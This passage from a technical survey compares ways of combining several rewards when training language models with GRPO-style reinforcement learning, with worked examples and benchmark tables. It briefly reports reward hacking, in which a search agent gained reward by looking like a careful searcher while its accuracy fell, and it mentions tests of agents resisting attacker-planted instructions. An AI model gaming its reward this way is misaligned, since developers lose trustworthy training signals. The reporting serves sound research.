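Separate normalization also discards information about the size of differences within a group, even when there is no noise. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.02 for every second of a program's runtime. In one group the programs take 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 seconds, and in another they take 10, 20, 30 and 40. The penalty's spread is 0.002 in the fast group and 0.22 in the slow one. Compared with a verifier reward whose spread is 0.5, the penalty is negligible in the fast group and substantial in the slow one, which is probably what the developer wanted.

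After standardization, the two groups have identical speed scores, from 1.34 for the fastest program to −1.34 for the slowest. Reducing the weight on speed doesn't restore the original difference between the groups, because it shrinks the scores equally in both. The batch step can't either, because the spreads are equal by then.

Graded correctness has the same problem. In a group of two programs, the normalized scores are the same whether one passes 100% of the tests and the other 98%, or one passes 100% and the other none. GDPO gives a stronger signal to a response that wins on two rewards, but the strength depends on the number of rewards won, not on the margins.

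### CorrGRPO: a new denominator

Three months before the end of 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a way to adjust GRPO without equalizing the components. Their method, CorrGRPO, keeps the summed reward and changes what GRPO divides it by. GRPO's denominator is the square root of the sum of all the variances and covariances. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1, and replaces each variance with 1:

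A = (R − μ) / √(sum of all correlations)

Their example has four responses and three rewards. Two of the rewards are near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.98, and the third has a correlation of only 0.11 with each of them. But the third varies far more than the others, and its variance of 14.17 makes up 91.1% of the covariance sum of 15.55. GRPO's denominator therefore barely reflects the overlap between the other two. In CorrGRPO's denominator, the overlapping pair counts nearly nine times as much as either pair that includes the third reward.

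The denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so every advantage in the group grows by a factor of 1.7. The third reward still has nine times the spread of the others in the numerator and determines which response ranks first. Hu and colleagues prove that CorrGRPO changes only the size of a group's update, never its direction, so it can't stop one component from dominating a group.

Small components can now greatly affect the size of the advantages. In the style example, the style scores favour the wrong answers, and CorrGRPO's advantages are about ±1.1. If the same tiny differences had favoured the correct answers, the advantages would be about ±0.26. A grader whose scores vary by only hundredths would therefore change the strength of the update about fourfold, so the method has moved the equalizing into the denominator.

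#### The coding results

Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model on 2,641 programming problems, with seven reward components for such things as format, running without errors, passing every test and speed. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks:

| Parameters | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
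| 1.5 billion | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GRPO and GDPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller model sizes, so normalizing the seven components separately made almost no difference at those sizes. CorrGRPO scored highest at every size. Most of its lead at 7 billion parameters came from one benchmark of 228 problems, where it solved 24.1% and GDPO solved 16.2%.

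CorrGRPO can't reorder the responses in a group, so its gains must come from changing how much each group counts relative to the others. When only one component varies within a group, the sum of correlations is 1, and CorrGRPO is the same as GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The format check had a coefficient of 0.05 and passing every test had 0.60, so a group split evenly on format alone gets advantages of ±0.025, and one split evenly on the tests alone gets ±0.30. GRPO gives both groups advantages of ±1.

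The correlations may matter less. In a separate run with two rewards, one for running without errors and one for passing, about 94% of programs ran without errors while the pass rate rose from 36% to 54%. At those averages, the correlation between the rewards rises from 0.19 to 0.27, which changes the denominator by about 3%. A run of GRPO without the division would show how much the correlations add, but the main coding comparison doesn't include one.

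CorrGRPO's gain also shrinks when the starting method is better. At 7 billion parameters, it added 1.3 points to CISPO and 0.2 points to DAPO, two GRPO variants that limit probability changes differently. Adding it to GDPO lowered the average from 48.88% to 48.21%. In that combination, CorrGRPO only multiplies all the advantages in a batch by one number, so the drop roughly shows how much such scores change for reasons unrelated to balance.

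On tool calling, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 1.8 to 2.7 points on average. In tests of agents that must complete a task while ignoring instructions planted by an attacker, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for one model and fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for another.

### DVAO: more weight for components that vary more

In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view to GDPO, arguing that a component with high variance carries a stronger learning signal and should count for more. Their method standardizes each component, as GDPO does, and then weights it by its spread in the group.

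Multiplying a standardized score by its spread undoes the standardizing, so the weighted sum is the plain centred total again. With σₖ as component k's spread after its coefficient, the formula reduces to

A = (R − μ) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ)

GRPO divides by the spread of the sum, and DVAO divides by the sum of the spreads, which is at least as large. DVAO's advantages are therefore GRPO's divided by the sum of the effective weights, which grows as the components conflict. The original four-response group, where the reward model scores 1, −1, 4 and 2, shows the result:

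| Method | Response 1 (correct) | Response 2 (correct) | Response 3 (wrong) | Response 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| CorrGRPO | 0 | −3.45 | 3.45 | 0 |
| DVAO | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 0.72 | −0.39 | 0.39 | −0.72 |

CorrGRPO more than doubles the push towards the wrong answer, because a strong negative correlation shrinks its denominator. DVAO reduces the push but does not change its direction. Only GDPO ranks a correct answer first.

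DVAO helps most when components nearly cancel. In the earlier group where correctness and shortness nearly cancel, response 2 gets an advantage of 0.08 from DVAO, 1.01 from CorrGRPO and 1.73 from GRPO. But DVAO doesn't help when only noise varies, because its denominator is then as small as GRPO's.

#### What did DVAO achieve?

Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models for 500 steps, with one reward for a correct maths answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The figures are averages over five benchmarks:

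| Training | 4B: correct | 4B: within limit | 8B: correct | 8B: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| GRPO, summed rewards | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Separate normalization, no batch step | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

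Equalizing the two components does not by itself explain GDPO's accuracy of 13.4%, about half that of the untrained model. The method in the row above also equalizes them, and it matches the summed rewards almost exactly. The two methods differ by the batch step, so the collapse must come from that step, or from the settings or code around it. GDPO did not collapse in Liu and colleagues' maths runs, which started from models that already wrote long reasoning.

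DVAO's benefit is more fairly measured against the summed rewards, which it beat by 3.2 points on the smaller model and 1.2 on the larger. In tool calling with a 7-billion-parameter model, DVAO reached 63.0% accuracy, GDPO 60.1% and the summed rewards 58.4%. Separate normalization without the batch step reached 44.3%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

In these experiments, variance is a good signal of how much the policy can learn from a reward, because both rewards lie between 0 and 1. A pass/fail component varies most when half the responses pass, which is when the policy has most to learn from it. If every group had matched the smaller model's averages, the length reward's share of the weight would have fallen from 40% before training to 6% after.

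The argument fails when a component varies because its grader is unreliable, as with the noisiest reward in the toy problem in *MO-GRPO*. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that DVAO may give such a component more weight. They also warn that groups of four or fewer may give poor variance estimates, and they tested only pairs of rewards.

### One reward per prompt

Another option is to avoid adding a response's rewards together. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FlowTTS-GRPO* on models that turn text into speech in a given speaker's voice. They used separate rewards for similarity to the speaker, intelligibility and sound quality. For each prompt, the training code picked one reward at random, with probabilities the developers could set, and scored the whole group of responses on that reward alone. Differences in scale then can't matter, because each group uses only one reward.

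However, random assignment still equalizes the components. If the code picks component k with probability pₖ, a response's average advantage is p₁z₁ + … + pₙzₙ, which is GDPO's sum with the probabilities as weights. A noisy component gets full-size advantages whenever the code picks it. The policy also learns about only one goal from each prompt, so when a group is scored on sound quality, training can reinforce a clear recording of the wrong words.

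Wang and colleagues compared random assignment with a weighted sum in which they first divided each reward by its standard deviation over the batch. The rewards oscillated early and then rose under random assignment. They rose faster and more steadily with the weighted sum, so Wang and colleagues adopted it. When they left out the scaling, sound quality improved much faster and speaker similarity more slowly, as expected given the larger spread of the quality scores.

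### PRISM: mixing policies

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* describes PRISM, which trains a separate policy for each reward and combines the policies when generating text. It also trains one negative policy to imitate responses that fail on any of the rewards. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects which policy it uses.

At each token, every policy gives each possible next token a score. PRISM combines the scores as

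z = α₁z₁ + … + αₙzₙ − γz₋

where z₋ comes from the negative policy and the α weights minus γ add up to 1. Suppose the correctness policy scores a token 2, the format policy 1 and the negative policy 3, with weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The combined score is 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.4. The combined policy writes the training responses, and each reward then updates its own prefix and the shared model. The negative policy updates only its prefix.

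Developers can change the weights without retraining because the weights are applied only when the model generates text. In a tool-calling test with three rewards, giving one policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 produced the best result on that policy's measure, whichever policy had the larger weight.

The largest gains came on science questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. These are its results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions:

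| Training | Right format | Right answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, summed rewards | 17.0% | 29.5% | 6.3% |
| GDPO | 26.3% | 28.4% | 8.7% |
| PRISM | 81.3% | 33.0% | 28.4% |

Most of the improvement is in format. The questions have four options, so 33.0% is not far above guessing. On a second 1.5-billion-parameter model, the paper reports an overall score of 71.3 for PRISM and 63.3 for GDPO, a lead of 8.0 points. But PRISM's component figures average 65.9, which reduces the lead to 2.6 points. On a 3-billion-parameter model, PRISM led the summed rewards by 0.6 points.

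In tool calling, PRISM was more accurate than GDPO on one measure (53.5% against 52.1%) and about equal on another. Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

PRISM needs an extra copy of the computation for every policy. With three rewards, the model processes each token four times, in training and in use, though running the copies in parallel keeps the delay per token close to that of a single pass. PRISM also standardizes each reward within the group, so a noisy reward still trains its own policy on noise. Setting that policy's weight to 0 later removes its direct effect, but not the changes its training made to the shared model.

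### Is high variance a signal or an accident of units?

A simple test for accidental influence is to change a component's unit. Recording run time in milliseconds instead of seconds makes its spread 1,000 times larger without changing how any program is judged. The scale of a reward model's scores is often just as arbitrary, and developers should remove influence that comes from such a scale.

Dividing a component by its typical within-group spread, averaged over many groups and then held fixed, removes its unit without equalizing its influence in every group. The component still counts for more in groups where responses differ more on it. In the run-time example, the slow group would keep its larger penalty.

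*SAW* removes units another way, by weighting each reward according to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A reward based on time has the same coefficient in milliseconds as in seconds. But the coefficient is only useful if the reward has a meaningful zero. Scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 have a coefficient of 10, and adding 10 to every score reduces it to about 0.1. The method therefore suits the share of tests passed better than a reward model's score, whose zero point is arbitrary.

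Multiplying rewards has the same strength and weakness. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* multiplies a quality score by a diversity score between 0 and 1, because adding scores on different scales could favour one of them. Changing the unit of either score multiplies every product by the same number, so the balance between the scores stays the same, but adding a constant to the quality score changes that balance.

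Noise can also make a grader's variance misleading, even when its scale is sensible. Developers can measure this noise by scoring the same responses twice, with a reworded grading prompt if the grader otherwise gives identical scores. If the style grader's scores for one response have a standard deviation of 0.01, noise accounts for about 80% of the variance in the group at the start of this section.

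A floor under the standard deviation limits the damage. With a floor of 0.1, the style scores in that group become −0.05, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.05 instead of running from −1.34 to 1.34. GDPO's sums become 0.95, 0.85, −0.85 and −0.95, so both correct answers rank above both wrong ones.

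## What should happen to a component that is already satisfied?

Once nearly every response earns a component's maximum, the policy has little left to learn from that component, but it can still lose the behaviour if training stops rewarding it. Developers therefore want occasional lapses to affect training without outweighing the components on which the policy still needs to improve. Normalizing each component separately makes this harder, because one rare failure in a group then has as much total influence as an even split between right and wrong answers.

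### One failure in a group of 16

Suppose 15 of 16 responses pass a format check. The scores have a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so the failing response gets a standardized score of −3.87 and the others get 0.26. Suppose also that eight of the answers are correct, including the badly formatted one:

| Response | Number in the group | GRPO advantage on the plain sum | GDPO's sum |
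|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 7 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |
| Wrong, right format | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |

The plain sum treats the badly formatted correct answer like a wrong one. GDPO pushes the policy away from that answer almost four times as hard as from a wrong one, even though the policy already gets the format right almost every time.

Groups that contain a failure become rarer as the component saturates. At a pass rate of 99%, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one. If half the answers are correct, format accounts for about 13% of the variance in GDPO's sums at that pass rate, compared with about 3% in GRPO's advantages.

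The extra pressure helps when the failures matter. In the maths runs by Liu and colleagues, the longest responses kept getting shorter under GDPO but grew again under GRPO.

Normalizing a satisfied component does harm when its remaining differences are noise. *SAW* gives an example with four responses, in which a nearly saturated component fluctuates by 0.05 and only one response has made real progress on the other component. Normalization gives that response 1.73 for its progress, but turns the fluctuation into scores of 1.41 and −1.41. If the −1.41 falls on the response that made progress, its sum is 0.32, and a response that made none beats it with 0.84. The plain sum can fail similarly when the progress is tiny. If the useful component gives one response 0.04 and the others 0, a fluctuation of ±0.03 can cancel that advantage.

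### Lowering the weight

The obvious remedy is a smaller coefficient. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights on length, training the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model each time. These are the results on AIME problems, where the untrained model got 55.4% right and exceeded the 4,000-token limit in 85.6% of its responses:

| Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over the limit |
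|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight barely changed how often the models exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at least 95% of responses stayed within the limit.

An example with a rare failure suggests why. In a group of 16, half the answers are correct and one of the correct ones is too long. With a length weight of w, GDPO gives that response an advantage of 1 − 3.87w, which is −2.87 at a weight of 1 and −0.94 at 0.5. At 0.25 it is 0.03, so training no longer discourages the long correct answer. Under GRPO the advantage becomes positive below a weight of about 0.53, but of these three weights only 0.25 makes it clearly positive.

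Under GRPO, changing a coefficient has a gradual effect only while the two components' spreads are similar, according to the analysis in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*.

### Gating

Gating pays the easy component only when the response satisfies the harder one:

gated r = r if the main reward is at least t, and 0 otherwise

In Liu and colleagues' gated version of the length reward, a response earns the length point only if it is correct and within the length limit. If the correctness and length rewards both have a weight of 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct answer over the limit scores 1, and a correct answer within it scores 2. A short wrong answer can't outscore a correct one at any positive weights, so the policy gains no reward by giving up on a problem quickly.

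They repeated the sweep with this reward:

| Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

At a weight of 1, gating raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but its share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and its overlong share rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. The accuracy gains are uncertain because the test has few questions and each setting had one training run. Gating also raised GDPO's average over all five benchmarks, from 68.8% to 70.4%.

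Liu and colleagues conclude that weights behave more predictably after gating. That is true of GRPO, whose overlong share rises steadily as the weight falls, but GDPO's overlong share jumps from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then hardly changes. GRPO's accuracy also nearly catches up with GDPO's at low weights, so the gap between the methods depends on the weight.

#### When the main reward is rare

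Gating the easy component on the hard one removes the easy component's signal from every group where no response satisfies the hard one. At 5% accuracy, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, so a gated format reward produces no update in them. The format experiments in *Agent World Model* suggest that an agent that still needs to learn its tool format would then lose its most useful signal.

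Verma used a softer gate on a search agent. With a plain sum of five components, held-out accuracy fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000 while the training reward rose to about 0.5. The agent was earning points for looking like a careful searcher. Verma replaced the sum with

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (the other components)

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference, from 0 to 1. The multiplier on the other components is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

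This gate is preferable to a hard one because it gives partly correct answers different scores, which training can compare. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward. If F1 is close to 0 on almost every attempt, this gate shuts too, and Verma recommends supervised training, partial credit or easier tasks before using it.

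Gating also means that penalties apply to correct answers but not to wrong ones. In Verma's formula, a perfect answer scores below a completely wrong one if the other components add up to less than −1.37, so developers need to limit the size of gated penalties.

#### When every answer is right

When every answer in a group is correct, a gated component is the only part of the reward that varies. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes this for a reward that shrinks slightly with every token of reasoning. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges these tiny differences to full-size advantages, so the paper drops that division.

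*ETR* (2026) treats the same effect as a benefit. It gives wrong answers −1 and correct ones 1 plus a bonus for efficient reasoning, and relies on GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation to emphasize efficiency among the correct answers. Brevity may well be all that is left to learn on easy questions, but GRPO gives the groups for those questions as much influence as groups in which the policy is still learning to solve the problem.

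### Weights that fall as a component saturates

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed SA-MRPO, which normalizes each component as GDPO does and then discounts it according to its saturation. The weight of a component becomes

w × (1 − s)^γ

Here w is the nominal weight, and s is the position of the component's batch average between its lowest and highest possible scores. The exponent γ sets the strength of the discount, and a γ of 0 gives GDPO. The discount factors are:

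| Average score, as a share of the range | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If the whole batch resembles the earlier group of 16, with 15/16 of responses in the right format and half the answers correct, a γ of 0.75 gives factors of 0.125 for format and 0.595 for correctness. The badly formatted correct answer then gets 0.595 − 0.125 × 3.87 = 0.11, compared with −2.87 without the factors. The other correct answers get 0.63 and the wrong ones get −0.56, so a badly formatted correct answer now scores somewhat higher than a wrong one.

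Wang and colleagues prove that when two components pull a response's advantage in opposite directions and the more saturated one is winning, the sign changes exactly once as γ grows, at

γ* = ln χ / ln(b₂/b₁)

χ is the size of the stronger pull divided by the weaker one before any discount. b₁ and b₂ are the headroom, 1 − s, of the more saturated and the less saturated component. In the example χ is 3.87 and the headrooms are 1/16 and 1/2, so γ* is ln 3.87 / ln 8, or 0.65. Training discourages the badly formatted correct answer below that exponent and encourages it above.

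In maths runs with two or three components, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with the largest gain on AIME, from 11.5% to 16.5%. It produced more overlong responses in 10 of the 15, though never more than 1.7%. In coding, where a second reward was for running without errors, its code passed more tests than GDPO's on three of four benchmarks. Each setting had one training run.

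#### SAW: relative variation

SAW computes each component's coefficient of variation over the whole batch. It weights each component by its share of the sum of these coefficients, and multiplies that share by the number of components when it runs on top of GDPO.

For a pass/fail component with pass rate p, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p). If 99% of responses pass the format check and 20% of answers are correct, the coefficients are 0.10 and 2.0, so the weights are about 0.10 and 1.90. The coefficient equals SA-MRPO's discount with a γ of 0.5, divided by √p, so SAW also gives extra weight to components that the policy rarely satisfies.

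SAW's gains were small. On tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% and GDPO's from 33.82% to 34.02%. With 3 billion parameters, it added 0.1 points to GRPO and 1.0 to GDPO. The paper averages four evaluations of each model, which captures noise in the test but not differences between training runs. SAW added under 3% to the time per step, though, while a method that compares the components' gradients added 159% to 189%.

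#### Focal Reward: many criteria per prompt

Open-ended tasks often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model scores one by one. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the weights of these criteria for each prompt. It estimates a criterion's saturation, P, from its average score across the group of responses, counting those with the highest total rewards more heavily. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by (1 − P + ε)², where ε is a small constant, and the code rescales all the weights to keep their original total.

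If the best responses score 95% on fluency and 30% on following a role-play instruction, the discount factors are 0.0025 and 0.49, a ratio of about 1 to 200. In an example Huang and colleagues give of the error they want to prevent, a fluent, detailed response earned a high reward without using the first-person voice the prompt required.

The experiments covered three models and six benchmarks. The better of the method's two versions, which differ in their starting weights, beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average for each model. With Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the score on hard criteria was 5.71 out of 10, up from 5.24 with fixed weights, while the score on easy criteria was almost the same (9.50, down from 9.51). The responses were also shorter.

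The weights have to keep adapting for this to work. When Huang and colleagues computed them once and froze them, the average score was 46.0, compared with 46.1 for fixed equal weights and 48.6 for the full method. Veto, a baseline that gates the reward on hard rules, did worse on average than the plain weighted sum with all three models. Gating on a judge's criteria may discard more useful signal than gating on a reliable correctness check.

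Other adaptive rules have added less. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 57.9 to 78.9 with fixed equal weights and to 79.5 with its own adaptive weights. A simpler rule that gives more weight to whichever component scores lowest reached 78.7, slightly below the fixed weights.

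### A direct comparison

Wang and colleagues compared most of these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for correct and short answers. The length reward was 1 up to 1,024 tokens and fell to 0 at 2,048. The averages cover four maths benchmarks, and the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across training runs:

| Training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Average length in tokens |
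|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 8.3% | 834 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 11.1% | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 22.2% | 487 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3% ± 2.7 | 25.6% | 574 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 25.6% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 28.3% | 856 |

SA-MRPO's main achievement here is matching the untrained model's average accuracy with answers about 39% as long. Its average was 2.1 points higher, but that gap is no larger than the variation between its own runs. Every trained model scored much lower than the untrained model on the AIME, the hardest benchmark. SA-MRPO offset that loss mainly on the easier MATH problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 77.0%. The evaluation cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which probably lowered the untrained model's accuracy.

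The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. SA-MRPO and GRPO had two training runs each, and the other methods had three. The GRPO runs also included a format reward and a KL penalty that the other methods didn't have, so GRPO's low score can't be attributed to summing the rewards alone. SAW's answers were the same length as SA-MRPO's, and the 2.5-point gap between the two methods is close to the run-to-run variation.

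GDPO's answers were much shorter than SA-MRPO's, so part of SA-MRPO's 7.3-point lead may come from putting less weight on length. Raising γ from 0.25 to 1 increased the correctness reward from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899. A smaller fixed length weight might have had a similar effect. A sweep of GDPO's length weight in the same setting would show how much the adaptation contributes.

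### Schedules fixed in advance

Developers can also change the weights on a schedule. *ToolRL* (2025) tried this for tool calling because its format reward usually rose sharply within the first 30 steps. One version scaled the correctness reward to a third of its normal size until step 30, then restored it to full size. Another started the format and correctness rewards with equal ranges, then gradually shrank the format reward and enlarged the correctness reward.

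A timetable depends on knowing which component will saturate first. In the SAW paper's run on the same task, correctness levelled off around steps 25 to 30, and format began to improve quickly only after that. ToolRL's timetable would have moved weight towards correctness, which had already levelled off. Rules based on current scores avoid this problem.

Reducing a component too early can also hurt performance. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) trained models to reason over retrieved documents while gradually reducing a reward for reasoning quality. A linear reduction did worst of the schedules it compared, lowering exact-match accuracy by 2.35 points on average, probably because the signal faded too soon. Without that reward, measured reasoning quality fluctuated and declined.

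### Can a satisfied behaviour decay?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SA-MRPO does not protect a component after lowering its weight. Each component pulls the model's parameters in some direction, and the update follows the weighted sum of these pulls. A component starts to get worse when the combined weighted pull of the others against it is stronger than its own.

Suppose the format and correctness gradients are equally large before weighting but slightly opposed, with a cosine of −0.3. At equal weights, both scores improve. If format's weight falls below 0.3 times that of correctness, the format score declines. Format's weight rises as its score drops, so the score settles at a lower level instead of collapsing. With a γ of 0.75 and correctness at 50%, that level is about 90%. This figure is only an illustration because real gradients change during training, but the measured rewards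 moved the same way. The average length reward was 0.997 under GDPO and 0.923 under SA-MRPO with a γ of 0.75.

Some slack is fine for length but unsuitable for safety or for a format that a parser requires. If 99.5% of responses are safe, a γ of 0.75 cuts the safety component to about 2% of its nominal weight, even though the remaining failures may be the ones developers care about most.

*JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a small model to judge other models' outputs, instead gives each component a target score and increases the component's weight the further its batch average is below that target. A developer could set a target of 0.99 for format and 0.8 for brevity, so that a lapse in format would quickly restore its weight.

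Part of the damage from a rare failure comes from punishing the whole response for it. A missing tag may involve a handful of tokens, but GRPO and GDPO lower the probability of every token, including those in a correct solution. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) notes that most methods for several rewards have this limitation because they change only how the components are combined. Its method instead distributes each component's advantage unevenly over the tokens, and the paper combines this with SAW's weights.

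### Headroom that training can't reach

A component can look unsatisfied because its maximum is out of reach. In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, the length reward was 1 − (length / 4,000)², with length in tokens, so only an empty response would earn the full point. A model that needs 2,000 tokens to solve a problem gets 0.75. SA-MRPO treats the missing 0.25 as room for improvement, although the policy could gain it only by reasoning less than the problem requires.

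Faulty graders have the same effect. Wang and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model by setting the length reward to 0 for a random share of responses, whatever their length. Without corruption, training improved correctness by 9.9 to 11.7 points. Corrupting 10% of the length rewards changed the result by at most 0.4 points, but corrupting 30% cost much more:

| Method | Change in correctness at 30% corruption, in points |
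|---|---|
| DVAO | −10.2 |
| GDPO | −5.9 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | −2.7 |
| SAW | −2.3 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | −2.1 |

DVAO lost nearly all its gain, probably because it weights components by their spread and the false zeros increased the spread of the length reward. The false zeros also lowered the saturation that SA-MRPO measures. With 30% of the scores forced to 0, measured saturation can't exceed 0.7, so at a γ of 0.75 the length component keeps at least 41% of its weight, compared with 3% at a measured saturation of 0.99. SA-MRPO still lost less than GDPO, which never reduces the weight. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences among the last three rows mean little.

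Developers can reduce the problem by measuring saturation against the best score the policy could realistically reach instead of the theoretical maximum. For a length reward, this score could be the average score of the shortest correct answers in a sample. For a grader that wrongly fails 5% of good responses, the best realistic score would be 0.95.
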